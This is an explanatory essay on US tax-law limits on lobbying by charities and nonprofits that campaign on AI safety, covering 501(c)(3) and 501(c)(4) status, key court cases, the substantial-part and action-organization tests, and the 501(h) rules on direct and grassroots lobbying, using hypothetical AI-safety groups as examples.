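# Legal limits on lobbying by charities and nonprofits that campaign on AI safety

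## Why nonprofit status comes with limits on lobbying

Charities in the United States and the United Kingdom may lobby, but only within limits. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, defines legislation to include referendums and action on bills by Congress, state legislatures and local councils, but not decisions by executive agencies or courts. The US limits are conditions on tax benefits, while the UK limits follow from the legal definition of a charity.

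These rules matter to nonprofits that warn of the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because many of them want new laws and some hold lobby days, when they bring volunteers to meet lawmakers. An organization's legal form largely determines whether it may hold a lobby day and whose money it may use.

### What happens on a lobby day

Citizens for Tested AI, a hypothetical US charity, has six employees and spends $1 million a year, mostly on public talks and explanatory reports. Its staff want Congress to pass a bill that would require outside safety tests of the most powerful AI models before release.

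In January the staff email their supporters and choose 60 volunteers from 25 states. Each volunteer then requests meetings with the offices of their own representative and senators. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, a manual for people who have never lobbied, advises allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting. Volunteers also look up which committees their legislators sit on and what they have said about AI.

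In April the group pays for flights and hotel rooms in Washington. On Sunday the staff explain the bill and rehearse the meetings, and on Monday the volunteers go to Capitol Hill. They will probably meet an aide, not the legislator. PauseAI's sample agenda lasts half an hour, with five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem and what it means to the constituent personally, five for the request, and ten for questions about the legislator's views. The volunteers ask whether the representative will co-sponsor the bill, and the aide usually promises to get back to them. Volunteers send thanks the same day, write again two weeks later, and may seek another meeting after a month or more.

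Suppose the whole exercise costs Citizens for Tested AI $80,000: $40,000 for travel and lodging, $30,000 for staff time, and $10,000 for rooms, meals and printing.

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, called for volunteers for a conference in Washington on April 11–14, 2026. It planned workshops on lobbying, visits to the offices of each participant's representative and senators, and a demonstration outside the Capitol.

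### Speech, exemption and deduction

Citizens for Tested AI can ask Congress for a law without anyone's permission, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the right to petition the government for organizations as well as individuals. The group also benefits financially from tax law in two ways.

One tax benefit is exemption from income tax. If the group earns $50,000 on its savings, it keeps all of it, while an ordinary company taxed at 21 percent would pay $10,500. The other benefit is that donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. If a supporter whose top tax rate is 30 percent gives $1,000 and can deduct the whole gift, her tax bill falls by $300, so the gift costs her $700. For a group that relies on donations and has little other income, the deduction is usually worth more than the exemption.

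An organization can have the exemption without the deduction, and the main American legal forms differ on exactly this point.

A 501(c)(3) charity, named after a section of the Internal Revenue Code, has both benefits. In return, it must limit its lobbying and stay out of election campaigns. Congress regulates private foundations, which fall under the same section, more strictly. They differ from public charities mainly in drawing their money from few sources, often one family or company, rather than many, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal guide for members of Congress. The IRS presumes that a new 501(c)(3) organization is a foundation until it qualifies as a public charity. A foundation owes tax on money it spends on lobbying.

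A 501(c)(4) organization, or social welfare organization, also pays no income tax, but its donors generally get no charitable deduction, as the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* confirms. It may lobby without limit to further its purpose. Lobbying can even be its only activity, according to Kindell and Reilly's *Lobbying Issues*, an IRS staff article from the mid-1990s.

In the United Kingdom, a charity must have only charitable purposes, such as education or the relief of poverty. Changing the law cannot be one of them, though a charity may campaign for a change in the law as a means to its purposes. Many charities are companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders and whose members promise to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails. Campaign groups that are not charities also use this form. They are not bound by charity law's limits on campaigning, but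 they do not get charities' tax reliefs.

### How the American limit arose

The limit on lobbying grew out of disputes over tax deductions. In 1919 the US Treasury decided that organizations formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda" were not educational, so gifts to them were not deductible. Donors sued, and the courts ruled inconsistently. In one case, the court allowed a deduction for a man's bequest to one organization but refused it for his bequest to another that taught the same theory of land taxation.

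The most influential of these cases was *Slee v. Commissioner* (1930). A donor had given to the American Birth Control League, which provided free medical services to married women and also lobbied legislators to repeal the laws against birth control. Judge Learned Hand considered the controversy over birth control irrelevant, but he objected to the League's political work because in political disputes "the Treasury stands aside". He accepted lobbying that merely serves a charitable end, as when a society against cruelty to animals seeks the laws it needs to prevent cruelty. The League failed this test because no evidence showed that it lobbied only to remove legal obstacles to its medical work.

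Congress added a limit to the statute in 1934, with very little discussion. Manny (2012), in *Nonprofit Legislative Speech*, traced it to a Senate Finance Committee meeting that March, where the chairman, Pat Harrison, moved to deny the deduction for gifts to any organization that tried to influence legislation. The motion passed without a recorded vote. By the time the text reached the Senate floor in April, someone had softened it so that a charity would lose its status only if lobbying was a "substantial part" of its activities.

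Senator David Reed, a member of the committee, then criticized the wording on the floor. He said the committee had meant to target "selfish" gifts, made to advance the giver's own interests. His example was the National Economy League, which wanted deep cuts in government spending and veterans' benefits, and which he had been fighting publicly. He conceded that the text went much further than the committee had intended, and that the drafters had faced "an impossible task". The provision passed anyway. Kindell and Reilly suspect that Reed's colleagues did not take his campaign very seriously and simply felt that charities should lobby less.

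Congress based its limit on how much a charity lobbied, whereas Hand had considered the lobbying's purpose. As Kindell and Reilly point out, the Birth Control League could have kept its deductible gifts under the 1934 text, whatever its legislative aims, so long as it lobbied little. A society against cruelty to animals would lose them if it lobbied a great deal, even if the lobbying closely served the animals. The same rule still applies to a charity that wants safer AI, and the merit of its cause does not entitle it to lobby more.

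Congress also did not say how much lobbying is substantial. A charity that guessed wrong could lose its exemption, and by the late 1960s lawyers and charities were pressing for a clearer rule. Manny counts nine bills over about six years. Their supporters argued partly that the law treated charities unfairly compared with businesses. In 1969 Senator John Sherman Cooper called it "disturbing" that companies could deduct lobbying expenses while charities risked their status by lobbying, and he warned that Congress would hear only one side. The committee reports added that small charities, unlike large ones, often could not afford to set up a separate lobbying organization.

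Congress added section 501(h) to the tax code in the Tax Reform Act of 1976. It lets most public charities choose to have their lobbying judged by whether their spending on it stays within fixed limits. A charity that exceeds the limits pays a tax on the excess, and it loses its exemption only if it repeatedly overspends by a large amount. Congress kept the 1934 test for charities that do not make this choice.

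### *Regan v. Taxation With Representation*

In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Congress may impose such a limit at all. Taxation With Representation of Washington (TWR) was a nonprofit that promoted its view of the public interest in federal taxation. It was formed to take over the work of two older bodies: a 501(c)(3) charity that published a journal and went to court, and a 501(c)(4) organization that lobbied. TWR wanted to do all of this as a single organization that could receive tax-deductible gifts. The IRS refused it 501(c)(3) status because lobbying would apparently be a substantial part of its work.

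TWR sued, arguing that the limit made a tax benefit depend on giving up free speech, and that it was discriminatory because veterans' organizations could receive deductible gifts and lobby without restriction. A federal appeals court rejected the free speech argument but accepted the one about veterans. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against TWR on both.

Justice William Rehnquist's opinion compares a tax exemption to a cash grant in the amount of the tax the organization would have owed, and a deductible gift to a grant of part of the donation. Congress gives the exemption to civic nonprofits generally, and further subsidizes charities that do not lobby substantially by making gifts to them deductible. On this view, TWR was asking for public money. It remained free to lobby, but "Congress has simply chosen not to pay for TWR's lobbying".

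TWR relied on *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). In that case, California had required people seeking a property tax exemption to declare that they did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government, and the justices treated the requirement as a penalty on speech. Rehnquist saw no such penalty here, because TWR could still collect deductible gifts for its other work if it went back to operating as two organizations. He also reasoned that Congress could reward veterans for their service, and that their advantage did not depend on what they said.

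Rehnquist wrote in the opinion that the case would be different if Congress handed out subsidies in a way that aimed to suppress dangerous ideas. A statute that let charities lobby freely for faster AI development but not for slower development would be open to challenge on that ground, whereas the existing limit applies to both sides.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the result for narrower reasons. He wrote that the limit in section 501(c)(3) would be unconstitutional on its own, because a charity that lobbies too much loses its tax exemption and its deductible gifts for everything it does, not just its lobbying. Citizens for Tested AI, for example, would lose them for its public talks too. Blackmun thought section 501(c)(4) solved this problem because a charity can create an affiliate under that section and lobby through it.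 The justices understood the IRS to require only that the two bodies be separate corporations and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for the lobbying. Blackmun warned that the arrangement would be unconstitutional if the IRS tried to limit a charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying or to stop the affiliate from speaking for the charity.

### Is the limit fair?

Critics still object that the limit burdens speech. Manny, a law professor, would abolish it for public charities. She grants that a charity can lobby through an affiliate, but notes that it must then run a second organization and raise money separately from donors who get no deduction. Those donors may also want different things from the charity's supporters, which would give the affiliate a different voice. She seems right about these burdens, and they fall hardest on small groups. A charity with a $1 million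 budget can probably manage a second set of accounts, but one with a single employee may just avoid lobbying Congress. This is an argument about good policy, though, and does not show that the government has silenced anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that charities might well serve the public better if they could lobby more, but left that judgment to Congress.

The complaint that the law favors business was much stronger in 1983 than it is now. TWR pointed out that companies could deduct certain lobbying expenses. The justices answered that granting one deduction did not oblige Congress to grant another, which settled the constitutional question but did not make the arrangement look fairer. Businesses could deduct what they spent on direct lobbying until Congress ended the deduction in 1993, as the appeals judge Stephen Williams later recounted. Manny still described some business lobbying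 as deductible in 2012, but the broad advantage that had troubled Cooper was gone. A company that lobbies Congress and a donor who gives to a 501(c)(4) organization now both generally pay with taxed income. The tax rules do not offset the far larger budget a company may have.

Reed's worry about selfish gifts also has some merit. If charities could lobby without limit, a few rich donors could set one up, lobby for their own interests and deduct the cost. Manny takes this risk seriously and imagines 27 donors joining forces so that their organization passes the public support test for charities, though she thinks other rules could contain most of the abuse. Investors in AI companies could set up such a charity as easily as people who fear AI.

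### Citizens who lobby for themselves

Unpaid citizens who lobby on their own behalf face none of these tax limits, because Section 501(c)(3) sets conditions for organizations that want a tax benefit, not for individuals. A nurse in Ohio who worries about AI can ask to meet her representative and both of her senators, as PauseAI encourages every US citizen to do. She can travel to Washington every month at her own expense to ask all three offices to support a bill, and she need not report any of it to the IRS.

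That remains true even if she first heard of the bill from Citizens for Tested AI and travels with its other volunteers. The limits apply to what the charity contributes to the day, which is the time its employees spend recruiting and training her, and the hotel room if the charity pays for it.

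## The substantial-part test and groups whose aim requires a new law

Most American charities have not made the 501(h) election, as Chung notes, so the substantial-part test still applies to them. In judging whether a charity's lobbying is substantial, the IRS considers money and the time spent by both staff and volunteers. The nurse from Ohio may therefore add to a charity's lobbying even if she pays for her own flight and hotel, provided she is lobbying on the charity's behalf.

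### Whose work counts

IRS lawyers have treated volunteers' work as the organization's own when the organization supported it. Kindell and Reilly describe a 1984 memorandum about members of a charity who worked on election campaigns. The charity had announced in its publication that it would send them, it paid some of their costs, and its officials knew about the work and did not stop it. The members also told people that they represented the charity. Most lobby days would fit this description. A volunteer's return visit to the Capitol a month later, without the charity's involvement, would not.

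Citizens for Tested AI brings 60 volunteers to Washington for two days. That is 120 days of work, or about half a year for one full-time employee.

Volunteer time matters more in a group with few staff. Suppose a charity has one employee, who works 240 days a year and never lobbies, and 100 volunteers, who each give three days to a lobby day and nothing else. The volunteers supply 300 of the group's 540 working days, so lobbying takes up more than half of its time, even if the event costs almost nothing.

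Time spent preparing to lobby can count as lobbying too. In a 1960 case about the League of Women Voters, the judges counted the time members spent studying public issues and agreeing on positions, according to Kindell and Reilly. If the staff of Citizens for Tested AI spend March comparing testing bills to choose one to support, the IRS could count that month as well as the two days in Washington.

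A 1975 memorandum by IRS lawyers, which does not bind the courts, lists two more considerations: how much publicity the charity gives its lobbying, and whether it lobbies continuously or intermittently. A single lobby day in April looks intermittent, but less so if volunteers write to the same offices every month until the next lobby day.

### Why there is no fixed percentage

Lawyers often treat 5 percent as a safe level of lobbying. The figure comes from Chief Judge Simons's opinion in *Seasongood v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1955). The IRS had objected to the Seasongoods' deductions for gifts to the Hamilton County Good Government League, which spent $2,534.90 in 1948. The League ran a radio forum, handed out literature on controlling rodents and reminded people to vote. Its committees also endorsed candidates and supported or opposed bills, which took members' time but hardly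 any money.

Seasongood testified that this political work took "something less than 5%" of the League's time and effort. He was the only witness, and the government did not successfully challenge his estimate, so the appeals judges accepted it and ruled that the work was not substantial.

This is a weak basis for a rule because the number was one man's estimate, and he stood to gain a deduction from it. Simons also took a narrow view of what counts as influencing legislation, and Kindell and Reilly note that later authority does not support that view. The case is still useful to groups that rely on volunteers because the judges measured effort when there was almost no spending.

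In *Haswell v. United States* (1974), an organization had spent between 16.6 and 20.5 percent of its budget on lobbying over four years, and the judges found this substantial. Kindell and Reilly report that the judges called the percentage only one measure, but a strong sign that the organization's purposes were no longer charitable.

Two years earlier, another appeals court had rejected a percentage test. Judge Barrett's opinion in *Christian Echoes National Ministry, Inc. v. United States of America* (1972) concerned an anti-communist ministry founded by the preacher Billy James Hargis. From 1961 to 1966, the ministry took in about $677,000 to $1 million a year and spent 52 percent of its income on radio, television, publications and postage. Hargis said he had never lobbied in Washington or supported a bill. The trial judge largely agreed, and found only one attempt to influence legislation,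 the ministry's support for a constitutional amendment on school prayer.

Barrett listed 22 appeals the ministry had made to its readers, including calls to abolish the federal income tax and leave the United Nations. He counted them as attempts to influence legislation even where no bill was pending. He weighed them against the ministry's aims and circumstances as a whole and concluded that they were "substantial and continuous". He wrote that a percentage would obscure the complexity of that judgment. The ministry lost its exemption, partly because it had also intervened in elections.

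As a rough guide, Kindell and Reilly conclude from these cases that up to 5 percent is usually treated as safe and anything above the *Haswell* range as substantial. If all $80,000 of its lobby day counted as lobbying, Citizens for Tested AI would be spending 8 percent of its $1 million budget on lobbying. That falls in the wide gap between the two levels, and no lawyer could promise that it was acceptable. In the 1975 memorandum, IRS lawyers considered 10 percent too high even as a trigger for a closer audit.

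Those lawyers advised against any fixed percentage of spending, since the budget is only one kind of evidence. They had a point, because under a spending test a group could send thousands of volunteers to Congress and report almost no lobbying. A flat 5 percent limit would also let a charity with a $500 million budget spend $25 million on lobbying, which few people would call insubstantial.

Because the test is flexible, charities cannot know in advance whether their lobbying will comply. When Congress created the 501(h) election in 1976, the Joint Committee on Taxation reported a widespread view that the vague standard encouraged "subjective and selective enforcement". Such enforcement is a serious worry for anyone campaigning on a divisive subject. The default test has become no clearer since. The law firm Venable (2026) still advises that the IRS has set no threshold.

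### What a charity loses

A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its exemption. All of its income then becomes taxable, and its donors lose their deductions.

Under section 4912 of the tax code, the U.S. Code's *Tax on disqualifying lobbying expenditures of certain organizations* (2021), a charity that loses its status because of lobbying also owes a tax of 5 percent of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that the charity would probably lose its status as a result, may together owe another 5 percent, and the IRS can collect all of that from any one of them. Managers owe nothing if they did not act willfully and had reasonable cause.

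For an $80,000 lobby day, each of these taxes would be $4,000, which is small next to the loss of deductible gifts. Congress had a different kind of organization in mind when it enacted section 4912, which followed 1987 hearings about the National Endowment for the Preservation of Liberty, a charity that reportedly received money from the Iran-Contra arms sales and campaigned for aid to the Nicaraguan Contras. A House committee reasoned that losing an exemption matters little to a charity that spends all its money on lobbying and shuts down before an audit. The tax on managers gives the people who run such a charity a reason to stay within the lobbying limit.

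The most lasting penalty comes from section 504 of the tax code, *Status after organization ceases to qualify for exemption under section 501(c)(3)*. A charity that loses its status through lobbying can never become a 501(c)(4) organization, the form that may lobby without limit. Congress also told the Treasury to write rules to stop charities from evading the ban, for instance by moving their assets to another organization that the same people control. Churches are exempt from the ban.

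Citizens for Tested AI could set up a 501(c)(4) affiliate while it is still in good standing, but it could not lobby heavily as a charity until the IRS objected and then convert to a 501(c)(4) itself. The bar on converting covers only organizations that once had charitable status, so on the wording of the statute, a new group could still apply under section 501(c)(4) if the IRS turned down its application for charitable status.

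### When the aim itself is the problem

Treasury regulations adopted in 1959 added a rule about a charity's goals to the limit on how much it can lobby. They deny charitable status to any "action organization", a term that covers charities that lobby substantially and also some groups because of their goals.

A group falls under this second part of the rule if its main objective can be attained only by passing or defeating legislation, and it advocates or campaigns for that objective instead of doing nonpartisan analysis and publishing the results. The IRS considers all the circumstances, including the group's founding documents.

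The regulation sets no minimum amount of lobbying. Under its wording, a group that spent 2 percent of its budget on lobbying could fail the regulation's test because the rest of its work promoted the same law. The rule partly restores Learned Hand's interest in why an organization lobbies, which the 1934 statute had moved away from.

American trust law is more permissive. Budnovitch (2017) quotes two standard trust treatises from the 1960s, by Austin Scott and George Bogert. Scott saw no good reason to deny that a purpose is charitable merely because it requires legislation. Bogert thought the better-reasoned decisions supported this view, as long as the change was to be achieved peacefully and by constitutional means. A trust to promote a ban on dangerous AI might therefore be a valid charitable trust under state law but not qualify under section 501(c)(3).

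In 1962 the IRS considered a corporation that taught a doctrine that could take effect only through legislation. The IRS accepted that some of the corporation's research and other publications were educational when considered alone. But the corporation also followed an announced policy of encouraging political action to put the doctrine into practice, and the IRS held that it was an action organization.

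In 1970 the IRS approved a group that studied the shared problems of local governments in a metropolitan area and recommended regional policies, some of which needed legislation. The group did not recommend or draft any bills or approach legislators, so the IRS treated its work as educational. A research institute could probably study the effects of a ban on advanced AI on the same terms. It would have to give a fair account of both sides, because *Haswell* defined "nonpartisan" that way.

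In 1967 the IRS also refused charitable status to an organization that promoted laws to protect animals, but the reason was that lobbying made up a substantial part of its work.

A group whose aim requires a law, such as a ban, could stay well within the fixed spending limits of the 501(h) election and still risk losing its status as a charity. Under the IRS's *Application of the expenditure test to expenditures to influence legislation*, a Treasury regulation, a charity that makes the election can still be classed as an action organization because of its aim, and lose its status as a result. Kindell and Reilly wrote that the action-organization tests should not be used to decide whether such a charity has lobbied substantially. That is consistent with the regulation, because the rule about aims is a separate ground for losing status.

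*Attempts to influence legislation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies section 504's permanent bar to charities that lose their status because their aim requires legislation, as well as to those that lose it for lobbying too much.

### The flat-tax commission

The closest parallel to a group that wants a ban on advanced AI is probably the tax reform commission that the Republican leaders in Congress, Bob Dole and Newt Gingrich, created in 1995 under Jack Kemp. Kemp set up a charitable trust, the Fund for the Study of Economic Growth and Tax Reform, to pay for the commission. It held public hearings around the country and in January 1996 published a report that urged Congress to replace the entire tax code with a single-rate system.

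The IRS refused the Fund charitable status, and the Fund sued. The Fund conceded that only legislation could achieve its aim, so the dispute was about whether it had advocated that aim or merely studied it. District Judge Urbina (1998), in *Fund for Study of Economic Growth & Tax Reform v. IRS*, agreed with the IRS. He found that the commission had not studied any alternative to a complete overhaul, and he quoted its director of research as saying that it did "not pretend to be a non-partisan commission".

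In *Fund for the Study of Economic Growth & Tax Reform v. IRS* (1998), the Fund argued on appeal that it had not actively campaigned. Judge Wald answered that the regulation covers an organization that "advocates *or* campaigns", so advocacy is enough without a sustained grassroots effort. She thought the commission had started from its conclusion and then tried to sell it to Congress, the president and the public.

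Wald called the ruling "quite narrow". An organization may study an issue that touches on legislation, reach a view and argue for it without necessarily becoming an action organization. It risks becoming one when it assumes the answer to a prominent and controversial legislative question and devotes itself to promoting that answer. Wald also deferred considerably to the trial judge's findings, and the Fund bore the burden of proof. Another judge could have decided a closer case either way.

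### Would the rule catch a group that wants a ban or a pause?

A hypothetical group called Ban Frontier AI asks Congress to prohibit the training of AI systems more powerful than today's, and its founding document states this as its purpose. It holds lobby days, runs advertisements and publishes reports that all reach the same conclusion.

There is a strong case that the rule applies to this group. Only a legislature can pass a prohibition of this kind, and the group campaigns for one. The group resembles the 1962 corporation, whose doctrine also needed legislation, and it fits Wald's description of an organization that starts with a conclusion and sells it. Calling the reports educational would not help, because the flat-tax commission had also published a report and held hearings.

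Asking for an international treaty would probably count as lobbying too. The Senate has to vote on treaties, and Barrett treated the Christian Echoes ministry's appeals about the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty as attempts to influence legislation.

The group's best defense is to say that its main objective is to prevent a catastrophe, and that a ban is one way to do so. Companies could voluntarily stop training larger models, perhaps under pressure from customers, employees or investors. Researchers could find ways to make the systems safe. Public education could change what engineers are willing to build. Federal agencies might also be able to act under their existing powers, and the IRS does not treat executive action as legislation. If any of these could achieve the main objective, it does not require a new law.

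The flat-tax ruling does not settle whether this defense works, because the Fund had conceded the point. The word "only" in the regulation favors the group. But the IRS would look at what the group does as well as how it describes itself, and a group that spends all its effort on Congress would struggle to show that it was seriously pursuing anything else. The IRS can also cite the group's public statements against it, such as a claim that competition prevents companies from stopping unless a law forces them to.

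A group's aim also matters more than its slogan. A group that campaigns for a pause has a real alternative to legislation, because a voluntary halt by every leading company would achieve its goal. This is especially so if the group spends much of its time petitioning companies and teaching the public. Ban Frontier AI seeks a legal ban, which companies cannot deliver, so it would probably lose its case unless it changed both its purpose and its work.

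Citizens for Tested AI is in a much better position. Companies can let outsiders test their models without a law, and most of the charity's budget goes to public education. The bill is a means to safer AI, not the charity's reason for existing. The charity's main legal concern is how much it lobbies, which it can measure and reduce.

Ban Frontier AI cannot solve its problem by lobbying less. It could broaden its aims and do real work toward them by means other than lobbying, or it could start as a 501(c)(4) organization and give up tax-deductible gifts. If it takes charitable status first and the IRS later revokes it on these grounds, section 504 permanently bars it from 501(c)(4) status.

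## Which parts of a lobby day count as lobbying

To measure its lobbying, Citizens for Tested AI must know which of its activities count. The substantial-part test doesn't define lobbying precisely, but the rules for charities that make the 501(h) election do. Suppose Citizens for Tested AI has made the election.

A charity that has made the 501(h) election counts only what it spends on lobbying, so a nurse from Ohio who pays her own way adds nothing to the total. The IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990) confirms that the rules for these charities set no limit on lobbying that costs the charity nothing, and that a charity that has not made the election cannot use the rules' definitions to interpret the substantial-part test.

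Section 4911 of the U.S. Code (2002) is broad. It covers any attempt to influence legislation by affecting public opinion or by communicating with legislators, their employees or officials who help to formulate the legislation. The IRS proposed detailed rules in 1986 and received more than 10,000 written comments. In 1988 it rewrote the rules so that far fewer communications would count as lobbying, and that version received fewer than 100 comments. The final rules came out in 1990, and the IRS called their standard for lobbying the public "very lenient".

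The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has the current text of *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. This regulation divides lobbying into direct and grassroots lobbying.

### Direct lobbying

A communication with a legislator or a legislator's employee is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A communication with another government official also counts if the official may help to formulate the legislation and the communication's main purpose is to influence it.

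A communication can count as lobbying without asking for anything. A volunteer who tells an aide that the testing bill is a good idea has lobbied, even if she never mentions co-sponsoring it.

Meeting a legislator is not in itself lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization gives a state legislator a paper on the state's environmental problems. Giving the legislator the paper is not lobbying because the paper contains no view on any bill or proposal.

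In another example, a newsletter that supports several bills has 10,000 subscribers, one of them a senator. Sending her a copy is not direct lobbying, because she receives it as a subscriber and not as a legislator. But if one of her aides writes to ask for more information, a reply that takes a view on a bill is direct lobbying unless an exception applies. Similarly, a letter sent to an aide after a lobby day is a second lobbying communication if it repeats the case for the bill, but not if it only thanks the aide for his time.

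### What makes legislation specific

Legislation counts as specific once someone has introduced it in a legislature. A proposal that nobody has introduced also counts if it is definite enough and the charity supports or opposes it. In an example from the eCFR, an organization reports on a law passed in one state and urges readers to ask their own legislators for the same law. This is lobbying even though no such bill exists in the readers' state.

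Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only proposals that were about to reach a legislature. The IRS refused because people often fight over a proposal long before anyone introduces it, and effective lobbying may prevent its introduction. The IRS was right, since a lobby day aimed at finding a first sponsor is as much an attempt to make law as one aimed at a final vote.

A draft bill is therefore specific legislation from the moment the charity hands it to an aide and recommends it.

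A slogan usually does not count as lobbying. In one example in the regulation, a pamphlet asks people to send their legislators a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America". The pamphlet is not lobbying, even though many drug bills are pending, because the phrase does not identify any of them and the organization backs no particular proposal. A pamphlet in favor of the "President's plan for a drug-free America" is lobbying, because people widely use that name for a specific bill.

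"Congress must take AI risk seriously" is like the coupon. "Congress should require outside safety tests before release" is much closer to a specific proposal because it describes what the law would do. The regulation does not define how much detail makes a proposal specific, so a careful charity would count the second statement as lobbying.

Legislation includes resolutions and, as the IRS interprets the term, Senate votes on nominations. Volunteers would be lobbying if they asked senators to reject a nominee to run a department that oversees AI. In a ballot measure, the voters act as the legislature, so telling them how to vote is direct lobbying. The measure becomes specific legislation when its supporters first circulate the petition to put it on the ballot.

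### When a treaty becomes legislation

Some groups want an international agreement to pause the development of advanced AI. A treaty that the president must submit to the Senate counts as legislation once the president's representative begins negotiating the American position with the other prospective parties, well before the Senate receives a text.

Until then, a charity that asks a senator to support a treaty is probably not lobbying under these rules. An IRS agent might argue that a detailed draft treaty is already a specific proposal that the charity supports. That reading seems weaker, because it would leave the rule on when a treaty starts to count as legislation with almost no effect.

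In the meantime, asking Congress for a resolution that urges the president to open talks still counts as lobbying, because a resolution is itself legislation. So does asking for a domestic law that pauses training until a treaty is in force.

Once negotiations begin, a volunteer who tells a senator that the treaty deserves support is lobbying directly. A charity that presses its views on the American negotiators is probably lobbying directly too, because the negotiators help formulate the treaty. A charity could lobby without realizing it, because governments do not always announce when exploratory talks have become negotiations, and the regulation gives no test for telling the two apart. The treaty rule does not cover agreements that the president can conclude without the Senate.

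### Regulators and the executive branch

Much AI policy is set by agency rules, and trying to influence those rules is generally not lobbying under section 4911. Trying to influence local bodies such as school boards and zoning boards is generally not lobbying either, because they count as administrative bodies even when voters elect them.

In one example, a state passes a law requiring day care providers to have licenses, and a week later an organization sends the responsible agency a detailed set of proposed rules. This is not lobbying, even though the agency's rules will have the force of law. If Congress passed the testing bill, Citizens for Tested AI could likewise spend as much as it liked telling the responsible agency how the tests should work.

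It could even ask legislators for help with this. In another example, an organization writes to its congresswoman to ask her to contact an agency about proposed regulations. The letter is not direct lobbying because it does not concern legislation.

The exemption depends on the subject of the contact, not on where the official works. Asking a White House official to support the testing bill is lobbying if the official may help shape the bill and winning that support is the main purpose of the contact. An organization that proposes a new park to a park authority is not lobbying, but it is if it supplies a budget for the authority to submit to the legislature. A contact that is not lobbying for tax purposes may still count under the federal law on registering lobbyists, which defines lobbying differently.

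### Grassroots lobbying

Grassroots lobbying is an attempt to influence legislation through the public. Like direct lobbying, it must refer to specific legislation and reflect a view on it. It must also encourage the audience to act.

A charity can encourage action in four ways under the eCFR:

- telling people to contact a legislator, a legislative employee or another official who may help to formulate the legislation
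- giving a legislator's address, phone number or similar details
- providing a petition, postcard or similar material to send
- naming legislators who will vote on the bill as opposed to the charity's view, as undecided, as the reader's own representatives, or as members of the committee that will consider it

Naming the bill's main sponsor to identify it does not count.

Citizens for Tested AI could therefore tell a million people that the testing bill is excellent and that Congress ought to pass it, and normally none of the cost would count as lobbying. The message would probably become grassroots lobbying if it included the phone number of the Capitol switchboard, or if the group's mailing software inserted the name of each reader's representative. One of the regulation's examples is a fundraising letter that opposes a bill and inserts the representative's name in this way.

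A stricter rule applies to paid advertising shortly before a vote. If an advertisement appears within two weeks before a full committee or a chamber votes on a highly publicized bill, the IRS presumes that it is grassroots lobbying, even without a call to action. This applies only if the advertisement takes a view on the bill's general subject and either refers to the bill or urges people to contact legislators about that subject. The charity can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements regardless of votes, or that the timing was unrelated to the upcoming vote. The rule covers television, radio, billboards and general newspapers and magazines, but does not mention the internet, where a campaign on AI would probably do most of its advertising.

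### Members and the public

An electing charity's spending limit for grassroots lobbying is a quarter of its limit for all lobbying, so it matters which kind a message is. Urging the public to contact legislators about a bill is grassroots lobbying, but urging the charity's own members to do so counts as direct lobbying, which in effect treats members as part of the organization.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), people are members of a charity, even without a membership card or a vote, if they pay dues or give money of more than a nominal amount, or if they contribute more than a nominal amount of time. A charity can also have a limited number of honorary or life members. The regulation does not define "nominal", but someone who gave $100 last year is almost certainly a member of Citizens for Tested AI, and so is someone who has volunteered at several of its events. Someone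 who only signed up for its newsletter is not.

A charity can also tell its members more than the public before a message counts as lobbying. If the bill is of direct interest to the charity and its members, the charity can praise the bill and name the undecided senators in an email sent only to members without the email counting as lobbying. The email becomes direct lobbying if it asks members to contact those senators, gives the senators' phone numbers or includes a petition.

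A message to members becomes grassroots lobbying if it asks them to recruit others to write to Congress. A petition with a full page of blank signature lines counts as a request to collect signatures from nonmembers.

When a written message goes to both members and nonmembers, the charity divides the lobbying cost between direct and grassroots lobbying if more than half of the recipients are members. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) is a document that asks readers to write to Congress and goes to a list that is 75 percent members. The organization reasonably assigns half of the cost to lobbying and half to educating its members. Of the lobbying half, 75 percent is direct and 25 percent is grassroots. If members were a minority of the list, all of the lobbying cost would be grassroots.

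This affects how Citizens for Tested AI should recruit for its lobby day. If its January email asks all its supporters to come to Washington and urge their representatives to back the testing bill, the email counts as direct lobbying when sent to donors and regular volunteers, and as grassroots lobbying when sent to people who merely subscribe. The charity should send separate emails to the two groups. It could also invite everyone to a weekend of talks about AI policy, without mentioning a bill, and explain the lobbying request later to those who sign up.

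### Four exceptions and their limits

The most useful exception is for nonpartisan analysis, study or research. The work may reach a firm conclusion and support a bill, but it must set out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. A fact sheet that leaves out the contrary evidence therefore doesn't qualify. In one of the eCFR's examples, a report on pesticides qualifies even though it calls for prompt legislation, because it also presents the advantages of pesticides and the costs of controlling them.

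A report on the testing bill could therefore argue that Congress should pass it, and the charity could give copies to every congressional office. The report would have to deal seriously with the cost of the tests, the delay to useful products and the chance that the tests miss the dangers that matter. It could not tell readers to contact Congress, and the charity could not distribute it only to people who already agree. The one-page handout that volunteers usually leave with an aide would rarely meet these conditions.

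If the charity wrote the report mainly for lobbying and later mails it to the public with a request to write to Congress, the cost of preparing it becomes grassroots lobbying. Only payments made within the six months before the report's first use in lobbying count. In the regulation's example, an organization pays $1,000 for a report in January and $500 in February, and first uses it to lobby on August 1, so only the $500 counts. A charity can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the request, for instance to universities and newspapers.

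A separate exception covers discussion of broad social and economic problems, even with legislators and even when related bills are pending. It applies only if the speaker does not address the merits of a specific proposal or urge the audience to contact lawmakers. Most talks about the dangers of AI easily qualify.

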